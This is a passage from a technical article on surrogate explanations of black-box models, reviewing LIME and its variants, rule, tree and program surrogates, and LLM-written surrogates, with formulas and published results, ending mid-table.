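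For tables with a very wide kernel, their formula simplifies to a comparison of two averages:

coefficient = average output with the feature in the original's bin − average output with it in another bin.

Suppose a model predicts an average price of 300,000 for sampled houses whose area falls in the same bin as the original house's, and 220,000 for the others. The coefficient for area is then 80,000, but this isn't the amount that one more square metre would add to the price.

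The formulas also imply that a column the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. For example, if a forest averages the outputs of 500 trees, each column's coefficient is the average of the coefficients that LIME would give it for the individual trees.

Mardaoui and Garreau reached similarly favourable conclusions for text. LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the output of a simple decision tree. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately the model's own coefficient multiplied by a measure of the word's prominence in the document.

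Their guarantee that the coefficients settle is much weaker at small widths. The required number of samples includes the factor exp(10/ν²), which has 70 digits at the default ν of 0.25. This is a cautious upper limit, and their experiments supported the theory with far fewer samples, but the theorem does not guarantee that 5,000 are enough.

### How the width can hide a feature

An earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), studied the simplest case, a black box that is itself linear. Distances were calculated using the sampled values rather than the bins. Each coefficient is then proportional to the black box's slope for that feature, but the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the width.

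One of their examples has ten features, and the black box uses two of them:

*f* = 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂.

With ν equal to 1, LIME gives *x*₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and *x*₂ about −4.1. The other eight are close to zero, as they should be. The features and directions are right, but a reader would wrongly conclude that *x*₁ matters almost three times as much as *x*₂. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore advise against giving much importance to the sizes of the coefficients. When they reduced ν to 0.53, the coefficient of *x*₂ vanished, although the model being explained still depends on *x*₂ just as strongly.

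LIME compares a feature's values inside the bin that contains the value being explained with values outside that bin. After weighting, the sampled values form a bell curve centred between the average of the data and the value being explained. Narrowing the kernel moves the centre towards that value. If the centre falls exactly in the middle of the bin, the values outside the bin balance on either side, so their average equals the average inside. For a linear model, the average outputs inside and outside the bin are then equal too, so being in the bin seems to make no difference to the prediction.

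This occurs when

ν² = *s*² (*v* − *m*) / (*m* − μ),

where μ and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the data, *v* is the value being explained and *m* is the middle of its bin. The right-hand side has to be positive, so this can happen only if *v* lies beyond the middle of the bin as seen from the average.

For example, take a feature whose values follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. One of its four bins runs from 0 to about 0.674 and has its middle at 0.337. If the value being explained is 0.5, the formula gives a kernel width of ν ≈ 0.69, at which LIME assigns the feature a coefficient of zero, however much the model relies on it. The coefficient has the right sign with a wider kernel but the wrong sign with a narrower one, because most of the weighted values outside the bin then lie above it, so being in the bin looks like having a low value.

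The black box here is perfectly linear, and the problem comes from reducing each number to a yes-or-no answer about its bin. In the "not good" example, the problem was that a linear surrogate could not represent the interaction between two words. Garreau and von Luxburg analyzed the standard software, which measures distance by bins, and also found that coefficients can cancel at certain widths.

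Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the surrogate generally gives the wrong output even for the case it is meant to explain. The "not good" surrogate has this error too. With *a* equal to 1, it predicts 0.25 for the full review, while the model's score is 0.1. Garreau and von Luxburg note that LIME is meant to be readable, not to predict accurately, but that this error can indicate how reliable the explanation is.

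Choosing the width still takes judgement. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list more than a dozen variants of LIME but still include the width among the settings users have to tune. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, name unstable explanations as one of LIME's two main weaknesses.

### Choosing which predictions to explain

Each LIME explanation covers one prediction, and reading thousands of them would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues' SP-LIME method (SP for "submodular pick") selects a few cases that together show as many of the model's important features as possible.

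SP-LIME first runs LIME on every case in a collection. It then gives each feature an importance, which is the square root of the sum of its absolute coefficients across all cases:

*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ |*w*ᵢⱼ|),

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the coefficient of feature *j* in the explanation of case *i*. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME looks for the set with the highest coverage among those that contain at most *B* cases, where *B* is the number that the user is willing to read.

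Suppose that there are three messages and that every coefficient is 1:

| Message | Words in its explanation |
|---|---|
| A | Host, NNTP |
| B | Host, NNTP, Posting |
| C | God |

"Host" and "NNTP" each appear in two explanations, so their importance is √2 ≈ 1.41, while "Posting" and "God" have an importance of 1. Message B has the highest coverage, about 3.83, so SP-LIME picks it first. Adding message A would not increase the coverage, while adding C would increase it by 1, so a user with time for two explanations gets B and C.

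Finding the best set is too slow for large collections. SP-LIME instead adds one case at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage the most. Coverage has diminishing returns, since a case adds less when the set already includes some of its features. Because of this, the method achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

That guarantee applies only to coverage. If LIME gives an important feature a coefficient of zero in every explanation, SP-LIME cannot select a case to show it. Ribeiro and colleagues also left a version of SP-LIME for images to future work, because superpixels, unlike words, have no obvious counterparts from one example to another.

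### The original tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on two sets of 2,000 reviews, one of books and one of DVDs. They first used two kinds of model that people can read, decision trees and linear classifiers, and limited each to ten words per review, so they could compare LIME's lists with the words the models had actually used. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. The test goes beyond fidelity because it examines what the model used as well as what it returned. But it covers only models that people can already read, and it doesn't check whether LIME's coefficients for the words are right.

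In the next test, they declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy. A prediction deserved trust if it stayed the same after they removed those words from the review. A simulated user had to decide from the explanation alone which predictions to trust. The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only if the user trusts most of the deserving predictions and few of the others. Each range covers four black-box models:

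| Method | Books | DVDs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5–96.7 | 91.8–96.6 |
| Parzen | 84.0–94.3 | 81.7–94.2 |
| Greedy | 45.0–53.7 | 46.6–58.1 |
| Random | 14.6–14.8 | 14.2–14.5 |

The Parzen method approximates the black box globally and ranks words by how steeply the approximation changes. The greedy method repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, and the random method picks ten words at random.

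The comparison between LIME and Parzen is the most informative because the simulated user applied the same rule to both, subtracting the effect of the untrustworthy words and checking whether the prediction changed. The greedy and random methods provide no coefficients, so the user rejected a prediction if its explanation contained any untrustworthy word. Ten random words would all be trustworthy only about 6% of the time, so the random method was bound to do badly.

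### The original tests with people

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked whether people could use the explanations to choose the better of two classifiers. Both sorted messages into atheism and Christianity. One had learned from the original messages, and the other from a version without many of the misleading words, such as those in the headers. The researchers also collected 819 web pages on each subject to find out how the classifiers would do on other material:

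| Classifier | Accuracy on the messages | Accuracy on the web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who looked only at the usual accuracy figure would choose the original classifier, which did only slightly better than guessing on the web pages. The participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw both classifiers' explanations for six messages, each using six words. Each combination of explanation method and message-selection method had 100 participants. Most participants chose the cleaned classifier with every combination, including those that used the greedy method instead of LIME. They chose it more often with LIME, and much more often when SP-LIME's selection procedure picked the messages than when the messages were random.

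Selecting messages with SP-LIME also helped in the experiment where participants marked words for removal. They removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME chose the messages and 157 when the messages were random, and the classifiers from the SP-LIME condition did better on the web pages. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average.

The best-known experiment used photographs of huskies and wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever the picture contained snow or a light background at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students with at least one graduate course in machine learning first looked at ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same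 pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed the superpixels behind each prediction.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority vote whether each one mentioned the snow. The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially after being asked how the classifier told the animals apart. Twelve had already suspected the snow from the predictions alone, though they had other theories too.

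The flaw was also easy to reveal with LIME. Snow fills a distinct part of the picture, so superpixels can isolate it, and the students only had to recognise that it was irrelevant. A classifier that relied on the colour tone of the whole photograph, like the "retro" model, could have made the same mistakes without any superpixel showing why.

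## Trees, rules and programs as stand-ins for a model

A linear surrogate cannot reproduce the four scores in the "not good" example, but a surrogate with conditions can:

```
if (the review contains "not") {
    if (it contains "good") { return 0.1; } else { return 0.3; }
} else {
    if (it contains "good") { return 0.9; } else { return 0.5; }
}
```

This is a decision tree written as pseudocode. It has perfect fidelity on the four texts, and a reader can see that "good" raises the score in one branch and lowers it in the other. Trees and rules are short when a few conditions settle the prediction, but they get long when many small effects add up. If a model adds a different amount for each of ten words, a linear surrogate needs ten coefficients and a constant, while an exact tree may need a separate outcome for each of the 1,024 combinations of words.

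### Growing a tree from a network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes TREPAN, an algorithm that builds one decision tree to imitate a neural network on all inputs. TREPAN needs the trained network and its training data. It only queries the network, so it would also work on other black-box models.

An algorithm that learns a tree directly from data keeps splitting the data into smaller groups, so it has few examples left when it chooses the lowest splits. Before each split, TREPAN gathers at least 1,000 cases that meet every condition on the path to that point, generating new ones if the data has too few, and the network classifies them. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, as LIME does for tables, so some generated cases may be as unrealistic as LIME's.

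TREPAN expands the tree first where this could improve fidelity most. It gives each unfinished node the priority

share of cases that reach the node × (1 − fidelity at the node).

A node that 40% of cases reach, with a fidelity of 0.9, has a priority of 0.04. A node that 10% reach, with a fidelity of 0.5, has a priority of 0.05 and comes first.

Each split can test whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. For the shop owner's reviews, a split might test whether at least two of these are true: the review contains "refund", it contains "broken", and it does not contain "great". This form is shorter when the result depends on how many conditions hold. Without it, "at least five of these ten" would take 252 combinations of five conditions. To build a split, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, each time either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one.

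TREPAN turns a node into a leaf, which gives a final answer, when a statistical test indicates with high confidence that at least 95% of the cases there belong to one class. This test is the only guarantee, and it applies to the kind of cases that TREPAN generates. Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 internal nodes to keep it readable, and leaves that exist only because of this limit have not passed the test.

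They tried TREPAN on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned trees directly from the data:

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

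TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. But in Eshbaugh's insurance example, the surrogate did worse than a simple model trained directly on the data. Imitating a network can therefore produce a better or worse simple model than training on the data directly, and the only way to find out is to compare the two.

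For promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on about one case in seven, and nothing in the tree marks where.

Whether TREPAN's trees are smaller than C4.5's depends on whether one counts nodes or the conditions inside the splits. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 internal nodes and 36 conditions, while C4.5's had 155 of each. On the other three tasks, TREPAN's trees had fewer nodes than C4.5's but more conditions, in some cases only slightly more.

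### Rules that cover only some cases

A TREPAN tree gives an answer for every input, including those where it is wrong. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed a local surrogate that gives no answer outside its stated conditions. This addressed a weakness of LIME, whose list of weights does not show which other inputs it applies to. For a review that calls a film "not bad", LIME may give "not" a weight in the film's favour, and a reader could wrongly apply this to a review that says "not good".

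An anchor is an if-then rule, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". For a black box *f*, an input *x* and altered copies *z*, a rule *A* that holds for *x* is an anchor if

precision(*A*) = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *A* holds for *z*) ≥ τ.

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. They define a rule's coverage as the share of all altered copies that satisfy it. In the two-word example, if the model classifies any score below 0.5 as negative, the rule "if the review contains 'not', the model predicts negative" has a precision of 1, because both texts with "not" score below 0.5. The rule omits "good", which is correct for predicting the category but leaves out the word's effect on the exact score.

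The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Measuring a rule's precision exactly would take too many queries, so the algorithm estimates it from samples, drawing most of them for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates at each stage so that one poor early choice doesn't spoil the result. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach the required precision with 95% confidence. The search always ends because a rule that lists every feature of the input is an anchor, though not a useful one.

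The guarantee therefore applies to altered copies and depends on how they are altered. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words with similar ones of the same part of speech instead of deleting them, which gives more natural sentences. For images, they pasted the chosen patches onto other pictures, and they admit the results were unrealistic.

In a study with 26 students, participants saw one or two explanations and then predicted what the model would do on new cases. The researchers told them to answer only when very confident. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other whether a released prisoner would be rearrested:

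| | Income, one explanation | Income, two | Rearrest, one | Rearrest, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with LIME | 68.3% | 89.9% | 98.1% | 72.9% |
| Correct answers with anchors | 100.0% | 87.4% | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| Cases answered with LIME | 89.2% | 78.5% | 55.4% | 63.1% |
| Cases answered with anchors | 43.1% | 62.3% | 24.6% | 45.4% |

Anchors led to far more correct answers in two of the four comparisons and made little difference in the others. In all four, the students answered fewer questions with anchors and answered them faster. Anchors seem to have helped mainly by showing people when they did not know enough to answer.

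Rules become long for borderline predictions. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction listed nine of his twelve recorded attributes. A reader could learn from it that almost any change would alter the prediction, but the rule would fit hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases.

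### Short programs as explanations

In 2016, the year they introduced LIME, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin also proposed programs as a more general form of explanation, in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*. They argued that no single form suits every model and every reader. A program can express a linear model, a tree, a list of rules or a mixture of them, and many people already know how to read one. They described the aim as decompiling a black box's behaviour near one input. A decompiler normally recovers readable source code from a compiled program, but theirs would have only the outputs to work from.

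The language is small. A program can use:

- true, false and fixed numbers;
- the input's features, such as whether a patient smokes or how old the patient is;
- "and", "or" and "not";
- addition, subtraction and multiplication;
- "if", "then" and "else".

It has no loops, recursion or variables, so it is much less expressive than Python. Singh and colleagues' examples also compare numbers, as in this line from a list of diagnoses:

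```
if RespIllness and Smoker and Age>=50: LungCancer
```

The search minimises the same sum as LIME, L + Ω, but with a program in place of the linear model. L is the negative of a weighted F1 score, so a program scores well if it returns "true" for the altered copies of the input that the black box puts in the class and for few others. Ω is zero if the program's expression has fewer than eight nodes (features, numbers and operations) and infinite otherwise.

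No formula gives the best program, and the number of candidates is too large to try them all. Singh and colleagues use simulated annealing, which makes random changes to one program and gradually becomes less tolerant of bad ones. Each change adds a node, removes one or replaces one. In the usual version of the method, a change that lowers the loss always stays, and a change that raises it by Δ stays with probability

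exp(−Δ/*T*).

The temperature *T* falls as the search goes on. A change that raises the loss by 0.1 has a 37% chance of staying when *T* is 0.1, but less than a 1% chance when *T* is 0.02. Accepting some bad changes early matters for programs because one new condition may make the program worse until a second is added. The method does not guarantee that the final program is the best one, nor does it offer a precision guarantee like an anchor's.

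Singh and colleagues tested a prototype on the income data and on records of hospital readmissions. For each dataset they trained a decision tree, a random forest and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. They then generated a program for one prediction by each model. Readers can check the programs for the decision trees against the path that the input takes through the tree. On the income data, the program was shorter than the path because it left out a test of education that made no difference in this case. On the hospital data, the program was almost right but omitted the tree's test of whether the patient was alive. The random forests needed more complicated programs.

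These are only examples. Singh and colleagues report no fidelity scores or tests with readers, and they left loops and user studies to later work. They say that a short program could give a beginner a rough account and a longer one could give an expert a more exact one, but the prototype did not explore this trade-off. It treats all programs of up to seven nodes as equally simple and rejects longer ones, however accurate they are. Seven nodes is a tight limit. If every feature, number and operation counts as a node, the condition in the lung cancer line already reaches it. The search could not have produced the full seven-line program that contains this line, which Singh and colleagues wrote by hand to show how readable programs are.

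### An LLM that writes the surrogate

An LLM can write a surrogate without a hand-built search. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this on models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Using 25 facts about each patient from the International Stroke Trial, they trained four kinds of model for each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. The four kinds were logistic regression, small neural networks, explainable boosting machines and gradient-boosted trees, the last two of which add up many simple pieces. They then added 24 copies of these eight models, each with one deliberate flaw.

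OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could not see a model's inner workings. It could only write Python code that submitted invented patients and received the model's predictions. It then had to write a surrogate as a sum of terms, each of which was a weighted input, the product of two inputs, or a "hinge" such as

0.03 × max(age − 70, 0),

which is zero up to age 70 and then rises steadily. For comparison, an analyst fitted a surrogate with smooth curves for the numeric inputs and two products that the researchers had chosen in advance.

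The models' predictions were in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. The log-odds are 0 when *p* is 50% and 1 when *p* is about 73%.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in log-odds | 0.126 | 0.186 |
| Mean R² | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| Terms in the surrogate | 128 (median) | 42 |

For a patient whose predicted risk is near 50%, these errors amount to about three percentage points for the LLM and nearly five for the analyst. The LLM's surrogate had the smaller error for 29 of the 32 models. Both had their largest errors on the neural networks, at 0.269 for the LLM and 0.302 for the analyst.

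Liu and Yang found that giving the LLM the weights (the numbers set by training) of the two unflawed neural networks added little, raising R² from 0.947 to 0.951. Their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), reached a similar conclusion for simulated networks.

### Whether 128 terms are a simplification

Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that researchers often treat simplicity as a practical substitute for transparency and look for compact models with few features and few interactions. By that standard, 128 terms are too many. The LLM's surrogates had a median of 25.5 products of two inputs, while the analyst's had two.

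Whether a surrogate is easier to read than the original model also depends on the original. The smallest neural network that Liu and Yang considered would have 217 adjustable numbers and the largest 1,921. A hinge contains two numbers, a weight and a starting point, so a surrogate with many hinges may hold nearly as many numbers as the smallest network. The surrogate is still easier to read, because each of its terms has a meaning on its own, which a single weight inside a network usually lacks. The case for a surrogate is much weaker with logistic regression, because those models were already sums of curves and weighted inputs with two products, much like the analyst's 42 terms. The LLM's surrogates all had at least 79 terms, so some were probably longer than the model they described.

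Much of the length may come from tracing curves. Of the 25 inputs, 21 are yes-or-no facts that need only one weight each. Apart from those weights and the products, roughly 80 terms remain for the four numeric inputs, which include age and blood pressure. A reader could look at four graphs instead of those terms. For one patient, many of the other terms also drop out, since a symptom the patient doesn't have contributes zero. The products remain difficult, because a reader who wants to know the effect of age has to find every product that contains it.

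Liu and Yang say that such a surrogate can be tested but that a clinician can't read it at a glance, and that a shorter one would be less faithful. They did not measure how much less. They prompted the LLM to use as many terms as it needed and counted the terms only after seeing the results. The analyst's surrogate also had a different form, so the extra 86 terms may not explain the whole difference in error. A better test would be to ask the same LLM for surrogates of 10, 20, 40 and 80 terms and report the error of each.

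### What the clinical audit found

The LLM also listed each model's problems, and a person would probably read that list first. Liu and Yang had planted three kinds of flaw. Some models underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age.

The LLM found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and almost always listed it first. All three failures were on the same model, the one with the smallest reversed effect. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws caught all 24. They knew what to look for when they wrote it, but the LLM's prompt also named the three kinds of problem. The study therefore doesn't show whether an LLM would find a kind of flaw that its prompt didn't mention.

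Of the LLM's 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real but small, and 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. On the unflawed models, the LLM listed an average of 17 problems. In most of the runs where it listed any, the first failed the test, so trusting the top item, which would serve a clinician well with a seriously flawed model, would serve them badly with an unflawed one.

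The patterns the models had learned were also an unreliable guide to medicine. The LLM found 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unflawed models, but only 68 held in patients who joined the trial later.

### Programs recovered from outputs alone

*Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford student project by Tey and Jiang, replaced the sum of terms with ordinary Python, including the loops and variables that Singh and colleagues had left out. Tey and Jiang wanted short programs that reproduce what an LLM does on a narrow task. Nobody knows the right program for an LLM, so they first tried their method on 11 hidden programs, such as one that converts marks to letter grades.

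They trained a small code-writing model by rewarding it for programs that gave the right outputs. When it was given example inputs and outputs, its programs matched the hidden ones on 91% of new inputs on average. This figure is inflated, because the model was trained on the same 11 programs and the average uses the best point in training for each. A second model, which had to choose its own test inputs over at most five rounds, reached 61%, up from 28% before training. Choosing informative inputs was evidently a large part of the difficulty. When the hidden program assigned letter grades, the generated programs tended to have the right structure but the wrong boundaries, for example starting an A at 90 instead of 93.

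Tey and Jiang then turned to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it whether to buy houses with various prices, sizes and distances from a school, and recovered this rule:

```
if (cost < 150000 and sqft > 1000 and distance > 0.2):
    return 'yes'
else:
    return 'no'
```

The program agreed with Gemini on 87% of new cases. This figure is hard to judge because Tey and Jiang don't report how often Gemini answered "no". If Gemini answered "no" 87% of the time, a program that always returned "no" would agree with it just as often. The last condition oddly rejects houses very close to the school, which might reflect a real preference or an accident of the sampled houses. In a second task, Gemini had to pick its favourite of two numbers, and a program that always returned the second agreed with it 72% of the time.

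Tey and Jiang claim only that such programs match the LLM's behaviour, not that they describe how it works. They suggest using a recovered program as a hypothesis for researchers who study a model's internals.

### Pseudocode for the network itself

Daniel Filan, who works on AI alignment, has proposed a much stricter standard, which he calls mechanistic transparency. He wants tools that take a trained neural network and produce something like pseudocode for its algorithm, so that developers can understand the network without running it. The pseudocode could use large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats". Each step would expand into more detailed pseudocode, down to pieces of the network small enough to understand with pen and paper within an hour.

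Filan's test of faithfulness is to replace every step with its expansion until nothing is left to expand. The result should be the original network or one so close that the differences don't matter. To be safe, he would deploy the rebuilt network instead of the original. A program recovered only from a network's outputs has no such connection to the network. If a network used the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, a program that added the numbers from 1 to *n* one by one could match its outputs perfectly and still fail Filan's test.

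Filan also requires steps that people can understand. With substitution alone, one could cut a 256-layer network in half and write "apply the first half, then the second", which would be exact and useless. But as with the English names in Knuth's WEB, substitution doesn't ensure that a step's name is accurate. A step called "detect cats" could expand into exactly the right part of the network and still respond to something other than cats.

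A programmer who read the proposal doubted that a capable network would divide into understandable steps. Because networks are trained for performance, he expected the result to resemble tangled code, with too many interacting parts for any team to follow. Filan hopes that adding a fairly simple measure to the training could help produce understandable networks. He accepts that some steps, such as recognising objects, may be hard to express in pseudocode and need other methods, but the pseudocode would at least show where those steps are and how the network uses them.

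Part of this now works for very small networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. They first rewrite a network as a program in their own version of RASP. If one simplifying assumption about the network holds exactly, the program's outputs are identical to the network's, but the program can be enormous. They then remove parts that barely affect the outputs and, where they can, replace tables of numbers with simple named operations.

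One network that finds the most frequent letter in a string became a program of 56 lines, and another became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Both programs shrank to three lines, which count the letters and choose the one with the highest count. Unlike Tey and Jiang's programs, these come from the networks' own parts, so they are evidence about how the networks work. But the match can be imperfect, because Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it makes the same predictions as the network, at every position that matters, for at least 90% of inputs.

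Among networks that could handle longer inputs than those they had trained on, the method worked for all 8 algorithmic tasks and for 9 of 14 tasks about simple formal languages. It failed for networks that could not handle longer inputs, which gives some support to the sceptical programmer's view that a network may have no short program to find. Huang and colleagues think a whole LLM is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

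Asking an LLM to read a model's weights directly is not yet a substitute for these stand-ins. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers, with no tools and no way to run the classifiers. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures in ten categories, it correctly found that the last layer separates the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, it still found the two groups, but it relied on the usual order and so got every pair of categories it interpreted wrong. It also mistook three networks trained on pictures of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks. Ahmed found no sign that the LLM traced the calculation from input to output, but tested only one LLM, mostly with single runs.

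## Where surrogate explanations mislead

Running LIME twice on the same prediction can produce two different explanations, because LIME draws its samples at random. Small differences are normal, but large ones also occur. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, explained one image classification twice, with 16,384 samples each time, and the two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4. The Jaccard index is the number of features that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Below 0.4, two lists of five superpixels have at most two in common. A reader who saw only one list would not know that another run could have produced a different one.

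### Why repeated runs disagree

Tan and colleagues trace the problem to the sample weights. In the version of LIME they analyze, each sample keeps or loses every superpixel with equal probability, and a sample that lacks *m* superpixels has the weight

exp(−*m*/σ²).

With their default σ of 0.25, the weight is exp(−16*m*), or about one ten-millionth for a single missing superpixel. If an image has 20 superpixels, a typical sample is missing ten of them and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one sample in 50,000 is missing at most one, so a run of 5,000 samples will probably contain no altered copy with just one missing. This version also penalises large coefficients in the final fit. Because the weighted errors are so small, the penalty dominates and pushes every coefficient towards zero, and chance largely determines which coefficients are largest.

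These figures depend on measuring distance by the number of missing superpixels. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for text measures distance differently, and its weights do not collapse this way.

The samples are also far from the original. On ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues found that the typical distance between a sample and the original image was about 0.7 times the original's distance from an all-zero image. They also lie on one side of the original, because LIME can only move a superpixel towards its replacement. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph 0.9 for "wolf". Painting one superpixel black lowers the score to 0.4, but blurring it leaves the score unchanged. LIME would rate the superpixel important with the black replacement and irrelevant with the blurred one, and neither would show what happens if the superpixel gets brighter.

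GLIME's main repair is to draw more of the samples that would have had a high weight, instead of drawing all kinds and ignoring most of them. One version keeps each superpixel with probability

1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)).

Tan and colleagues prove that this version approaches the same coefficients as LIME with far fewer samples. It still needs a suitable width, σ. For an image with 20 superpixels, about three samples in ten lack at least one superpixel when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.25, only about one in 440,000 does, so nearly every sample is the untouched image. Repeated runs would then give similar results, but those results would show almost nothing about individual superpixels. Other versions of GLIME add a little random noise to the input instead of replacing parts of it, so there is no replacement to choose and the samples fall on both sides of the original.

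### Samples on both sides of a decision

Khadka and colleagues argue that sampling near the case is not enough. If the case is far from the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, nearly all the samples get the same answer, so the surrogate shows little about what would change it. Their method, ABLE, starts with 150 slightly altered copies of the case. For each copy, it looks for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, then the smallest change that flips it back. The result is a pair of points close to the boundary, one on each side, and ABLE fits a linear classifier to all the pairs.

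Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six tabular datasets, including records of credit defaults, incomes and breast tumours. They trained three kinds of neural network on each and explained 100 cases per dataset. They measured fidelity with R² and stability with the Jaccard index of the top five features before and after adding slight noise to the case. For comparison, they included LIME, GLIME and CALIME, a variant that learns causal relationships between columns so that its made-up rows are more realistic. The times below are for the simplest kind of network:

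| Method | Fidelity | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.11 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.15 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 | 52 |
| ABLE, fastest version | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.12 |
| ABLE, highest-fidelity version | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.37 |
| ABLE, using outputs only | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.12 |

GLIME made explanations slightly more stable on these tables but no closer to the model. ABLE improved fidelity much more. For a network that predicted forest types, LIME's fidelity was 0.026, compared with 0.972 for ABLE's best version. LIME scored higher in some cases. For one of the income models, its fidelity was 0.946, compared with 0.874 for ABLE's best version.

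The comparison favours ABLE, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood is small, and a straight line fits most smooth curves well over a short enough stretch. Size may not explain much of the gap, since making the neighbourhood five times wider in a separate test lowered ABLE's fidelity only from 0.908 to 0.890. Still, a fair test would score every method on the same points. Unlike LIME, three of ABLE's four versions also need access to the network's internal calculations.

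ABLE's coefficients describe the nearest point where the model's answer would change, which may be some distance from the case being explained. That is useful to a loan applicant who wants to know what would turn a refusal into an approval, but less useful to someone who wants to know what the model does with similar applicants.

None of this guarantees realistic inputs. The mushroom dataset in these tests contains only categories, such as colours, which the researchers turned into numbers. Adding noise to one of these numbers can give a value that matches no category. CALIME addresses realism directly, but its explanations were by far the least stable and took hundreds of times longer to produce than LIME's. A user can also keep the samples close to the case being explained, since a small change to a real record usually produces a plausible one.

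### Surrogates that can bend

A linear surrogate cannot follow a curve, even with better samples. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) therefore proposes HF-LIME, which builds its surrogate from hinges, like those in GPT-6 Astra's clinical surrogates. HF-LIME also samples directly from a ball around the case, by picking a random direction and then a random distance.

Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five tabular datasets with three kinds of black box and six neighbourhood widths. On average, its error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. The error of LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same kind of ball-shaped sampling with an ordinary linear surrogate, was 47% lower than LIME's. Most of the improvement therefore came from better sampling, and the rest came from the hinges. All three methods were tested on the same kind of points, which makes this comparison fairer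 than ABLE's, although those points came from the neighbourhood that HF-LIME and LEMON train on.

Shrestha and colleagues also call their explanations more stable, but they measured how much the error varies from case to case. They did not check whether two runs on the same case give the same explanation.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos did check this for their own surrogate, a neural decision tree. It starts as an ordinary decision tree fitted to the samples. They then replace each hard split with a gradual one and adjust all the splits together to bring the surrogate closer to the black box. They tested it on eight tabular datasets, with a neural network as the black box. Stability here is the average similarity between the coefficients from repeated runs, with 1 for perfect agreement:

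| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
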